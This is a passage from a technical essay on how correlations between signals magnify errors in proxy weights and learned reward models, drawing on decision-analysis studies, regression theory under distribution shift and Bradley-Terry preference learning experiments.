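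Equal weights do badly when signals are negatively correlated. McClelland calculated that on the quarter-circle, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal-weight scores explain only 12.4% of the variance in the true scores. They would explain 80% if the signals were uncorrelated. The swapped-weights proxy does even worse, since its scores have a correlation of −0.75 with the true scores.

He also compared equal weights with putting all the weight on the more important signal. At a correlation of −0.93, the single signal tracks the true score better once its true weight exceeds 0.58, only about 1.4 times the weight of the other signal. With uncorrelated signals, the threshold is 0.71, or about 2.4 times the other weight. On the frontier, knowing which signal matters more is often more useful than including both, which is the opposite of the advice that Wainer and Dawes drew from prediction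 studies.

The curves are smooth and symmetrical, and real frontiers may not resemble them. McClelland noted that one can construct sets of undominated options with any correlation from 0 to −1. He invited readers to find a reasonable example weaker than −0.7, but supported his range with only two real cases, the cars and a set of police bullets.

### How much value a wrong choice loses

These correlations may exaggerate the harm. Someone choosing a single option doesn't care how a proxy ranks the rest of the frontier, and if the best few options are nearly equal in value, picking the wrong one loses little value. McClelland agreed that correlation was the wrong measure for decisions. He instead divided the true value of the proxy's top-ranked option by the highest true value available.

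On the quarter-circle, with true weights of ¼ and ¾, the best option is (0.32, 0.95), which has a true value of 0.79. Optimizing with equal weights gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a true value of 0.71, about 11% below the best. Swapping the weights gives (0.95, 0.32), which has a true value of 0.47, 40% below the best. We can use McClelland's formulas to repeat the calculation for his other frontiers.

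| Frontier | Correlation between signals | Correlation between true and swapped-weight scores | Value lost with equal weights | Value lost with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-square (a = 8) | −0.73 | −0.23 | 2% | 8% |
| Rounded (a = 3) | −0.86 | −0.54 | 6% | 24% |
| Quarter-circle (a = 2) | −0.93 | −0.75 | 11% | 40% |
| Straight (a = 1) | −1 | −1 | all options tie | 67% |

The objection is right about the near-square frontier. The proxy ranks more than half of all pairs there in the wrong order, but its top choice has 92% of the best attainable value because the options near the corner are all good. The objection is also partly right about the quarter-circle, where a correlation of −0.75 sounds worse than keeping 60% of the value. On a quarter-circle, the share of value kept equals the correlation that the two objectives' scores would have if the signals were uncorrelated,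 which is 0.60 in the running example.

The objection fails on the straight frontier. A weighted sum with unequal weights is highest at the end that is best on the signal with the larger weight. The true objective is highest at the option with all of z₂ and none of z₁, which has a true value of ¾. The proxy is highest at the other end, where the true value is ¼. A proxy with equal weights scores every option the same, so a random pick from an evenly spaced set would lose a third of the maximum true value on average.

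Small errors in the weights also matter less when measured by lost value. If the true weight is 0.25 on the quarter-circle, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the attainable value, so the flat maximum still holds there. McClelland found that getting the order of the weights wrong causes larger losses. With a = 1.1, a severe tradeoff, even weights of 0 and 1 lose less than 10%, provided the larger one is on the right signal.

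Correlation can also understate the harm from equal weighting. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, give an example of four undominated cars whose equal-weight scores correlate at 0.90 with their true scores. That correlation comes mostly from the gap between two good cars and two poor ones, and choosing by equal weights still results in the wrong car and loses 17% of the attainable value.

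The percentage of value lost depends on where zero is on the scale. By the Automobile Club's weights, the BMW that Newman's equal weights selected was worth 59 points and the best car, the Volvo, was worth 68. McClelland counted this as a loss of 13%. But the worst cars scored 44, so the choice gave up 9 of the 24 points between the best car and the worst, or 38%. Which figure is more informative depends on whether the alternative to a good choice is a bad car or no car.

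### The Denver police bullets

In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet because, it said, the bullet too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that such bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets.

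Hammond and Adelman, who published the case in *Science* in 1976, had policymakers decide what a bullet should achieve and ballistics experts separately rate 80 bullets on those aims. According to Dawes, the policymakers named three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The ratings on the last two were almost identical, which in effect left two signals. McClelland puts the correlation between stopping effectiveness and low risk of injury at −0.98.

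The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and Dawes presents the case as a success for equal weights. He adds in a footnote that only eight of the bullets were undominated, so any weighting rule would have chosen one of those eight.

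The footnote is less reassuring than it seems, because undominated bullets can differ enormously. The eight ranged from very little stopping effectiveness to a great deal, which is what the two sides had been arguing about. McClelland found that a weighted sum could select only three of them. The table gives their scores on scales from 0 to 1, where 1 is most desirable.

| Stopping effectiveness | Low risk of injury | Weight on stopping effectiveness that selects it |
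|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | below 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | above 0.54 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. Someone who gives avoiding injury three times the weight of stopping an attacker values this bullet at 0.715, and someone with the opposite weights values it at 0.425. Each values their best bullet at 0.75, so the first loses 5% and the second loses 43%. Equal weights therefore suit one side much better than the other, even though they look neutral. Either side would lose 67% if the bullet were chosen using the other side's weights, as on the straight frontier.

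Dawes and McClelland used different baselines. The standard bullet was dominated, meaning that another bullet was better on both injury and stopping effectiveness, so the city could improve on it without deciding how much injury to accept for a gain in stopping effectiveness. Among the bullets that were not dominated, any gain on one measure meant a loss on the other, so the choice depended on the weights.

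### More than two signals

With more signals, the loss that offsets a gain in one can be spread over several others, so the negative correlations on the frontier are weaker. If every pair among k signals has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), or the variance of their sum would be negative. This limit is −1 for two signals and −0.14 for eight. In McClelland's simulations with three or more signals, the average correlation was close to the limit on every frontier he tried. He also cites a Massachusetts school board that had six ways to divide a fixed budget among four subjects. The individual correlations ranged from −0.96 to 0.73, but their average was −0.33, almost exactly the limit for four signals.

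With eight signals, even a correlation of −0.11 between every pair has a large effect. It cuts the variance of their sum from 8 to about 1.8, leaving little variation in overall quality, which is what positively weighted objectives agree on. In the eight-signal version of the running example, the correlation between the true and proxy scores falls from 0.60 with uncorrelated signals to −0.09. A developer who looked only at the pairwise correlations could easily miss this effect, because −0.11 looks negligible.

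McClelland went too far, however, in calling a negative average inevitable on the frontier. Stillwell and Edwards' example began with eight cars scored at random on four attributes. The six correlations between attributes were all positive and averaged 0.32. After they removed the four dominated cars, one attribute correlated at −0.89 and −0.62 with two of the others, but three of the six correlations were still positive, and the average was 0.02, still above zero.

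In 1973, David Seaver ran a larger simulation, later reported by Stillwell and Edwards, that measured how this affects the scores. He generated 1,000 options with five attributes each, 100 of them undominated, and set the true weights at 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. The table gives the correlation between the true scores and those from four other sets of weights.

| Weights used | All 1,000 options | 100 undominated options |
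|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| 1, 9, 25, 49, 81 | 0.16 | −0.27 |

Nine of the ten correlations between attributes were negative among the undominated options. The weights in the top row are in the right order and did almost equally well in both columns, even though the ratio between the largest and smallest is 9 to 1 instead of the true 81 to 1. The weights in the wrong order went from weakly useful to harmful.

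*Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* (Fasolo, McClelland and Todd, 2005) uses simulations to test how many attributes a shopper can safely ignore. The simulated shopper chose among 21 products with six attributes. The correlations between attributes were 0.5 in one set of products and −0.11 in another. The true weights were either equal or fell steeply, from 0.41 for the most important attribute to 0.03 for the least. The shopper looked at the attributes in order of importance, stopped after some number of them and picked the product with the best weighted sum so far. Loss ran from 0 for the best product to 1 for the worst, and anything below 0.1 counted as a good choice.

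With positive correlations, 35% of the products were undominated, and one or two attributes were enough for a good choice. With negative correlations, 95% were undominated, and the number of attributes needed depended on the true weights. The shopper needed five of the six attributes if the weights were equal, but only the most important one if they were steep. Fasolo and colleagues also simulated choices using the correlations among real digital cameras on a shopping website. These correlations averaged zero because large positive and negative values cancelled out, and the results were close to those for the negative set. An average correlation near zero therefore doesn't mean the weights can be ignored.

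The finding that one attribute can be enough fits McClelland's result about putting all the weight on the more important signal, but both assume that the chooser knows which signal is more important. Fasolo and colleagues never had their shopper start with the wrong attribute, which is the mistake built into the swapped-weights proxy.

Positively correlated signals make it hard to test whether people can put the weights in even the right order. In a 1978 experiment, Schmitt used feedback to teach people a weighted formula. The weights they stated afterwards reproduced the formula's scores as well as statistically fitted weights did. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, objected that Schmitt's signals had large positive correlations, so poor weights would have passed the same test. In their own experiment, 17 people learned to price diamonds from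 four ratings over 100 trials. Some saw diamonds with uncorrelated ratings, some had one large positive correlation among the ratings, and some had two large negative ones. Overall, scores based on people's stated weights closely matched the true scores, in a test that included conditions where poor weights could have failed.

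## How a changed covariance magnifies a small weight error

Weights estimated from data or stated by people will be slightly wrong. We can calculate how much loss a given error causes under any set of correlations.

### What a wrong weight costs

Let d = v − w be the errors in the weights. In the running example d = (½, −½), because the proxy gives truthfulness half a unit too much weight and instruction-following half a unit too little. An answer's proxy score therefore differs from its true score by d₁z₁ + d₂z₂. If we square this difference and average it over the population, we get the mean squared error:

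d′Rd = d₁² + d₂² + 2ρd₁d₂

Wainer borrowed the formula from Bert Green and used it to measure how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) uses the same kind of average for a regression's extra error on new data.

An answer that is good on both signals gets too much credit for its truthfulness and too little for following instructions, and these errors largely cancel. They add up when an answer is truthful but ignores the instructions, so the overall effect of the weight error depends on how many such answers there are.

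We can split any weight error d into a part along the sum, where both weights are off by the same amount in the same direction, and a part along the difference, where they are off by the same amount in opposite directions. The loss per unit of d₁² + d₂² is 1 + ρ for an error along the sum and 1 − ρ for an error along the difference. If the correlation moves from 0.9 to −0.9, the loss from an error along the difference rises from 0.1 to 1.9, a factor of 19, and the loss from an error along the sum falls by the same factor. The weights in the running example always add up to 1, so any error in them lies entirely along the difference.

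| Correlation between signals (ρ) | Squared error of the swapped-weights proxy | Variance of the true score | Error as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 80% |
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 330% |

The last column grows more than 19-fold because the true scores also vary less as the correlation falls. At a correlation of −0.9, giving every answer the average score would produce a squared error of 0.29, less than a third of the proxy's.

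A very small error can still be small after being multiplied by nineteen. Assuming a bell curve, as before, if the developer uses weights of 0.30 and 0.70 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, the two objectives rank 0.7% of pairs differently at ρ = 0.9 and 2.9% at ρ = −0.9. The magnification does serious damage only when the original error was sizeable and the high correlation hid it.

Squared error also includes mistakes that leave the ranking unchanged, such as doubling both weights. Only the part of d that changes the tradeoff between the two signals affects which answer is chosen.

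### More than two signals

With more signals, the sum and the difference give way to a longer list of combinations. For any correlation matrix, we can find as many combinations as there are signals, all uncorrelated with one another and at right angles as lists of weights. These are the eigenvectors of R. The variance of each combination across the population is its eigenvalue, λ, once we scale the combination so that its squared weights add up to 1. The cost of a weight error is then the sum, over all these combinations, of λ times the squared error in that direction:

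d′Rd = λ₁e₁² + λ₂e₂² + … + λₖeₖ²

Here eᵢ is the part of d that lies along the i-th eigenvector. An error has little effect if it lies along a combination of signals that hardly varies across the options, but the effect becomes large if that combination starts to vary. Rozeboom used the same decomposition to find the worst case for equal weights.

If eight signals with unit variance all correlate with each other at 0.6, their covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 5.2 for the signals' sum and 0.4 for each contrast between them. If every correlation drops to −0.11, the sum's eigenvalue falls to 0.23 and the contrasts' eigenvalues rise to 1.11. The same error in how the weights trade one signal off against another then produces 2.8 times as much squared error.

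### Errors in weights learned from data

So far the weight error has been fixed in advance, but when a developer estimates the weights, the old correlations also affect which errors are likely.

Suppose the developer has n answers with known signals and a noisy measurement of each one's true score, where the noise has variance σ². Least squares picks the weights that best fit these measurements. The errors in these weights average zero across samples, but in any one sample the squared error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is about σ²/(nλ). The error is larger when λ is small because the data provide little information about the weight on a combination of signals that barely varies.

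In the population that supplied the data, the two effects cancel exactly. Each direction has an expected squared weight error of σ²/(nλ), and each unit of that error adds λ to the squared prediction error, so the direction contributes σ²/n whatever the correlation. With two signals the total is 2σ²/n. This is why statisticians tend not to worry about correlated predictors when they only want predictions. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021), a paper on clinical prediction, repeats the standard advice that the correlations are generally harmless if they stay the same in new patients, and it tested only that case.

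In a new population the costs change but the errors do not, and the cancellation ends. The expected squared error becomes

(σ²/n) × trace(R_new R_old⁻¹),

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. With two signals, the trace is the new variance divided by the old variance along the sum, plus the same ratio along the difference.

| Old correlation | New correlation | Ratio along the sum | Ratio along the difference | Trace |
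|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 19 | 19.05 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.13 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

If the correlation moves from 0.9 to −0.9, the developer would need about nine and a half times as many examples to get back to the original accuracy. The last row shows that training on uncorrelated signals avoids this problem, because the trace is then 2 whatever the new correlation is, as long as each signal's variance stays the same.

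In the running example, suppose the developer has 200 answers and noise with a variance of 1, roughly the variance of the true scores. At ρ = 0.9 the expected squared error is 0.01, or 1% of the variance of the true scores. At ρ = −0.9 it is 0.095, or 33% of their variance at that correlation. Weights fitted to the original answers wrongly favor truthfulness over instruction-following about 6% of the time. With 200 answers whose signals were uncorrelated, that would happen in fewer than one in a million fits.

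A fit can learn the tradeoff between the two signals only from answers on which they clearly differ. Such answers are scarce at ρ = 0.9 but common at ρ = −0.9. The training data are therefore least informative about the tradeoff, which is what the new ranking depends on most.

*Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (Hou and Zheng, 2026) gives a fuller version of the formula for large samples. It assumes a linear relationship with the same weights and noise in both populations. It also has terms for the intercept and for a change in the signals' averages, but these shift every new option's score by the same amount, so they don't change the ranking. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) uses the same kind of trace to bound part of the error of ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights.

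Using a more sophisticated method to fit the same data does not help much. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that if the model has the right form, ordinary maximum likelihood, which here amounts to least squares, is already optimal for the new population. Extra information can help, but it does not always improve the tradeoff. One of Hou and Zheng's methods rescales the fitted scores using the known average and spread of outcomes in the new population. This often reduces the squared error, but it does not change the ranking because it multiplies every weight by the same number.

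### Different weights with almost the same fit

Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that with three or more predictors, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data worse than the best set by exactly the same small amount. He called these sets fungible, meaning interchangeable. With two predictors, there are only two such sets, one on each side of the best. Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the Extrema of Fungible Regression Weights*, showed how to find the fungible sets most and least similar to the best one.

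UCLA OARC's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* predicts the writing scores of 200 students from their reading, maths and science scores. The best weights explain 46.7% of the variance. It then generates 200 other sets of weights that each explain 46.2%. The table gives the best weights and, of those 200 sets, the two with the highest and lowest weight on reading.

| Set of weights | Reading | Maths | Science | Variance explained |
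|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.255 | 0.316 | 0.211 | 46.7% |
| Highest weight on reading | 0.350 | 0.257 | 0.166 | 46.2% |
| Lowest weight on reading | 0.155 | 0.368 | 0.250 | 46.2% |

A point of reading is worth 1.36 points of maths in the second row and 0.42 in the third. The tradeoff differs by a factor of more than three, while the loss in fit is half a percentage point.

We can use these weights to calculate what would happen if the correlations between subjects changed, assuming the predictions follow a bell curve. Among the original students, the predictions from the second and third rows correlate at 0.98 and would rank about 7% of pairs of students differently. If reading, maths and science were uncorrelated, the predictions would correlate at 0.87 and rank about 16% of pairs differently. If every pair of subjects correlated at −0.4, the predictions would correlate at 0.41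 and rank about 37% of student pairs differently.

Even the sign of a weight can be uncertain. *Fungible Regression Coefficients* (Ender, 2024) uses the same data to predict social studies scores, and the best-fitting weight on science is 0.044. When the explained variance is allowed to fall from 41.9% to 41.4%, that weight ranges from −0.054 to 0.141.

Fungible weights are all the weights whose errors d give the same loss of fit, d′Rd, which is 0.005 in both examples if we standardise the outcome. More generally, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that for least squares and ridge regression, the weights that fit within a given margin of the best fit form an ellipsoid around the best weights. With two signals at ρ = 0.9, this is an ellipse about 4.4 times as long in the direction that trades one weight against the other as in the direction that raises both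 equally. The developer can therefore estimate how much overall quality counts much more precisely than the tradeoff between the two signals.

A larger sample can help an analyst tell such weights apart. With the 200 students in the writing example, the loss of fit is far too small to be statistically significant, so all the sets of weights in the table are compatible with the data. With 10,000 students and the same results, the loss would be highly significant, and the analyst could reject the two extreme sets, provided the model had the right form.

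The usual formula for fitting a reward model to people's choices is a type of logistic regression. Jones (2013), in *Fungible weights in logistic regression*, extended the method to that case and simulated samples from 64 populations. The shape of the set of near-equivalent weights again depended on the correlations between the predictors, and also on the direction of the true weights. So fitting to choices instead of ratings does not remove the ambiguity in the weights.

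### When a signal is missing

If a proxy scores only truthfulness, z₁, the weight that least squares fits to it also includes part of the missing signal's effect, because the two signals are correlated. The fitted weight is w₁ + ρw₂, where w₁ is the true weight on z₁, w₂ is the true weight on the missing signal, and the excess, ρw₂, is called omitted-variable bias. At ρ = 0.9, the fitted weight is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.925, or 3.7 times the true weight.

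| Correlation between signals (ρ) | Weight that least squares gives z₁ | Correlation between z₁ and the true score | Squared error if the weight stays at 0.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| −0.9 | −0.425 | −0.79 | 1.93 |

At ρ = 0.9 the inflated weight is right for prediction, and a developer who checked it on more answers from the same source would find nothing wrong. At ρ = −0.9 the proxy ranks 79% of pairs in the wrong order. The proxy goes from useful to harmful at ρ = −⅓, where the harm from neglecting instructions begins to outweigh the benefit of being truthful. People's values are the same in all three rows, but someone who refitted the proxy for each row could easily think that people had changed how much they value truth.

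A signal that nobody values can gain weight in the same way. Suppose length correlates at 0.8 with instruction-following and not at all with truthfulness. A fit that includes truthfulness and length but omits instruction-following will give length a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

In *Collinearity*, a review for ecologists, Dormann, Elith and colleagues give an example about plant growth. Suppose only rainfall limits growth in a region, but temperature and rainfall are correlated there. A model may then predict growth well from temperature. If the climate warms and rainfall stays the same, the model will predict a change in growth that does not happen.

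In least squares, leaving out a signal does not bias the other weights if it is uncorrelated with the other signals. In logistic regression, the remaining weights shrink even then, as Gilbert and Miratrix explain in *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression*. The model assumes a fixed amount of noise, so when the missing signal adds to the unexplained variation, the fitted weights get smaller. This matters less for a ranking, because if the missing signal is unrelated to the others, all the weights shrink by roughly the same factor, which largely preserves the tradeoffs between signals.

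### What more data can and cannot cure

Estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/n as long as the training correlation is not perfect, but they can start very large. If the correlation changes from 0.99 in training to −0.9, the trace is 190, ten times what it would be with a training correlation of 0.9 and the same final value.

Collecting the right kind of examples helps a lot. Suppose the developer replaces a tenth of the answers from the ρ = 0.9 collection with answers from a collection where ρ = −0.9. The correlation in the mixture is then 0.72, and the trace for the new population falls from 19.05 to 6.8. The developer would need 2.8 times as many answers from the original collection to get the same improvement.

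If two signals are perfectly correlated in training, no number of examples can determine their separate weights. When z₁ and z₂ are identical in every answer, weights of ¼ and ¾ give the same scores as any other pair that adds up to 1. The data determine only the sum of the weights, and the software's default determines how that sum is split. Many programs choose the smallest weights that fit, which here are ½ and ½. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) finds the same limit in a much more flexible family of models. More training data cannot remove the error that arises when the test data vary in directions along which the training data did not vary, or which the model cannot represent.

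More data also doesn't correct the error caused by omitted signals. Least squares converges to the weight of 0.925 as the number of examples grows, so a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in that weight.

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) proves that a small disturbance left out of a linear model can shift the fitted weights, even with unlimited data. If the disturbance never exceeds δ in size, the shift can be up to δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the signals' covariance matrix. For two signals with correlation ρ = 0.9, γ is about 0.32, so the shift can be 3.2 times δ. If the correlation then changes to −0.9, the typical error in the scores can reach 4.4 times δ.

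Their simulation used ten signals in five pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. More data barely reduced the total absolute error in the ten weights, which was 3.24 with 500 examples, 3.18 with 2,000 and 3.17 with 10,000. But the test was deliberately unfavourable. As they describe it, the disturbance was a weighted sum of the signals, aimed in the direction in which the signals varied least, so nothing in the training data could have separated it from the stable weights.

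Shen and colleagues also fitted models to the sale prices of houses built between 1900 and 1919 in King County, Washington, and used the models to predict the prices of houses built later. The errors rose with the building date for every method they tried. Changing correlations between features such as floor area and number of bathrooms may well be part of the reason. But buyers may also value those features differently in newer houses, which would change the true weights too.

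### Where linearity matters

The trace formula assumes that the true score is a weighted sum. If it is, a strong correlation makes the estimated weights less precise but does not bias them. *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) confirmed this in simulations with collinearity equivalent to a correlation of up to 0.99 between two signals, and warned that omitted variables or a curved relationship could change this result.

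If the true score is not a weighted sum, the best weights can depend on the population. Suppose people judge an answer by its weaker side but are somewhat more forgiving about instructions, so that the true score is the lower of z₁ and z₂ + 1. At ρ = 0.9, an answer's instruction-following is hardly ever more than a standard deviation below its truthfulness, so the best-fitting weights are 0.99 on truthfulness and 0.01 on instruction-following. The resulting scores have a correlation above 0.99 with the true ones. At ρ = −0.9, instruction-following often falls that far below truthfulness, and the best weights are 0.70 and 0.30.

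When the correlation between the signals changes from 0.9 to −0.9, the weights learned at 0.9 give scores that correlate at only 0.61 with the true scores. Refitting the weights on unlimited new data would raise this to 0.64. The main fault is the straight-line form, which was invisible in the original population because the second signal almost never had any effect there.

Dormann and colleagues tested how well models predict when they are not given the correct functional form. They simulated 4,000 training sets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 signals, 20 of them in four correlated clusters. The outcome depended on the signals in one of five ways, from a single linear effect to curves and interactions. They compared 23 methods, including regression, ridge regression and several kinds of machine learning, on new data with the same correlations, altered correlations or none.

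Most methods predicted well when the correlations stayed the same or changed only slightly. When the correlations disappeared, every method's errors became larger and more variable to some degree, especially for models trained on strongly correlated signals. For comparison, Dormann and colleagues included a model that already had the correct formula and only had to estimate its weights. Its errors came from the noise they had added to the outcomes.

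The trace formula explains why the reference model did so well. With 1,000 cases and their noise level, if two signals correlate at 0.99 in training and not at all in the new data, the typical prediction error rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. Imprecise weights therefore probably account for little of the accuracy the other methods lost. Those methods also had to select the relevant signals and their form, and while the signals in a cluster were correlated, a wrong choice predicted almost as well as the right one.

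## Learning reward weights from human comparisons

The trace formula assumes that the developer has a noisy measurement of each answer's true score. But developers who train reward models usually have only people's choices between two answers, so they must infer the weights from those choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a reward r, and the chance that a person picks answer a over answer b depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

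P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. Developers fit the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss equal to the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs.

In the running example, answer D scores one point higher than C under the true objective and one point lower under the swapped-weights proxy. If a person picks D over C, that choice adds 0.31 to the true objective's loss and 1.31 to the proxy's. If a person picks A over B, the choice adds 0.13 to both losses, because A scores exactly two points higher than B under both objectives.

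The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 3 on one question and 2 on another doesn't necessarily mean that the first answer is better. For the same reason, *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that learned scores can be compared only between kinds of answers that are linked by similar comparisons in training. A signal with the same value in both answers, such as the topic of the prompt, also cancels out, unless it changes how much another signal matters. For example, brevity may matter more in a summary than in a story.

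If the reward is a weighted sum of truthfulness and instruction-following, the rewards of two answers differ by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences in truthfulness and instruction-following. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on these differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. But a reward model starts from the numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a text, not from these two differences. There are 4,096 such numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. The reward model therefore has to learn how to measure truthfulness from these numbers as well as how much weight to give it.

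### Which pairs reveal the tradeoff

If people always pick the answer with the higher true score, their choices can reveal the relative weights of the two signals only when each answer is better on one signal, because an answer that is better on both wins under any positive weights.

If we treat each signal as an objective, the two objectives correlate at ρ, so by the arccos formula they rank arccos(ρ)/π of pairs differently. This equals ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, the share of conflict pairs. The table applies both formulas to a dataset of 15,000 pairs, again assuming a bell curve. Its last two columns count the pairs that the true weights of ¼ and ¾ rank differently from two other sets of weights.

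| Correlation between signals (ρ) | Conflict pairs | Pairs that rule out ¾ and ¼ | Pairs that rule out 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 (50%) | 4,430 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 4,430 (30%) | 2,340 | 230 |
| 0.9 | 2,150 (14%) | 1,090 | 110 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 removes about three quarters of the useful pairs, but more than a thousand still contradict the swapped weights, so a developer who knew both signals could easily reject those weights. The developer would have far fewer pairs for estimating the tradeoff more precisely.

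The way developers collect choices can remove some of these pairs too. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that people may refuse to choose when two aims conflict, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. A common workaround is to treat the refusal as irrational and discard the pair. If people refused to choose whenever the aims conflicted, the remaining data would fit any positive weights equally well.

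Drago and colleagues instead let people label a pair as incomparable, and they fit a separate reward for each aim. These labels record that two aims conflict, but not how much of one a person would give up for the other. Fitting the rewards is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aims, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so an algorithm can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best.

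### What noisy labels change

People sometimes pick the answer with the lower true score, and this can make their choices more informative, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the options. If people make more mistakes when the scores are close, in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of each choice also reveals how far apart the scores are.

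Pairs without a conflict can then reveal the tradeoff. Suppose one answer is two points more truthful than the other and one point better at following instructions. With the true weights, people pick it 78% of the time. If it instead leads by one point on truthfulness and two on instruction-following, they pick it 85% of the time. With the swapped weights, they pick it 85% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second.

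Conflict pairs are still more efficient. A developer would need about 430 choices, split between the other two kinds of pair, to show at two standard errors that instruction-following counts for more. About 60 choices would be enough with conflict pairs in which each answer is one point ahead on a different signal.

The extra information is only as reliable as the assumed form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. People also make mistakes because they miss things. Suppose they check the facts in only half of their comparisons and treat the two answers as equally truthful in the rest. For small differences between answers, the fitted weight on truthfulness is then about half what it should be. If people would actually give up three points of truthfulness for one point of instruction-following, the fitted weights would imply that they give up six.

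*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice. If attention varies between comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit can even get the ranking wrong. The paper also finds more cycles than chance would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. In a cycle, one model tends to beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first, a pattern that cannot be reproduced by giving each model a single score.

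Noise can also differ from answer to answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot then determine both an answer's average reward and the spread around it. Under the paper's bell-curve model, two further judgements per answer, the probabilities that it clears a lower and a higher standard of quality, are enough to determine both.

### Reward models trained on correlated signals

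Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much correlation harms an actual reward model. Each of their four training sets contained 15,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They used the true objective to pick the winner of each pair and broke exact ties at random, so ties were the only source of label noise. They passed each prompt and answer through a frozen copy of Meta's Llama-3-8B and trained a small neural network to output a reward from the model's activations. They repeated this three times for each training set.

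They tested each reward model on 15,000 new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on 15,000 pairs that all contained a conflict.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflict pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

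From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on conflict pairs. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would see just the smaller drop, because that test contains so few conflict pairs at high correlations. If conflict pairs make up 14% of the test, losing 6.7 points on them lowers total accuracy by only about one point. The third row is the closest to ordinary practice, since the two signals correlate at 0.63 across the whole of UltraFeedback.

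The size of the errors suggests that wrong weights are only part of the explanation. With whole-number ratings, the true objective favors the answer that follows instructions better in almost every conflict pair. The only exceptions are pairs in which that answer is one point better on instruction-following but three or more points worse on truthfulness. A reward model that measured both signals perfectly but had swapped weights would therefore get nearly all the conflict pairs wrong. The actual models got more than half right. They probably measured both signals imprecisely, and more so as the signals became harder to tell apart in training.

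Even with uncorrelated signals and almost noise-free labels, the models ranked only 69.3% of familiar pairs correctly. The random labels for ties lower the best possible score by an unknown amount. The network also had only 15,000 pairs to learn from, fewer than four for each of the about 4,000 internal numbers it took as input. Dawes's rule of thumb for ordinary regression was 15 to 20 observations per predictor. Using more data, or training the whole reward model instead of only a network on top of a frozen one, might improve the scores on both tests.

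Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the falling accuracy as a statistical difficulty, not a failure of identifiability. They use positivity, a condition from causal inference that here requires every combination of signals to have some chance of appearing. Even the training set with a correlation of 0.9 meets this condition because some conflict pairs remain, so unlimited data would identify the right weights.

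### When the prompt and the objective coincide

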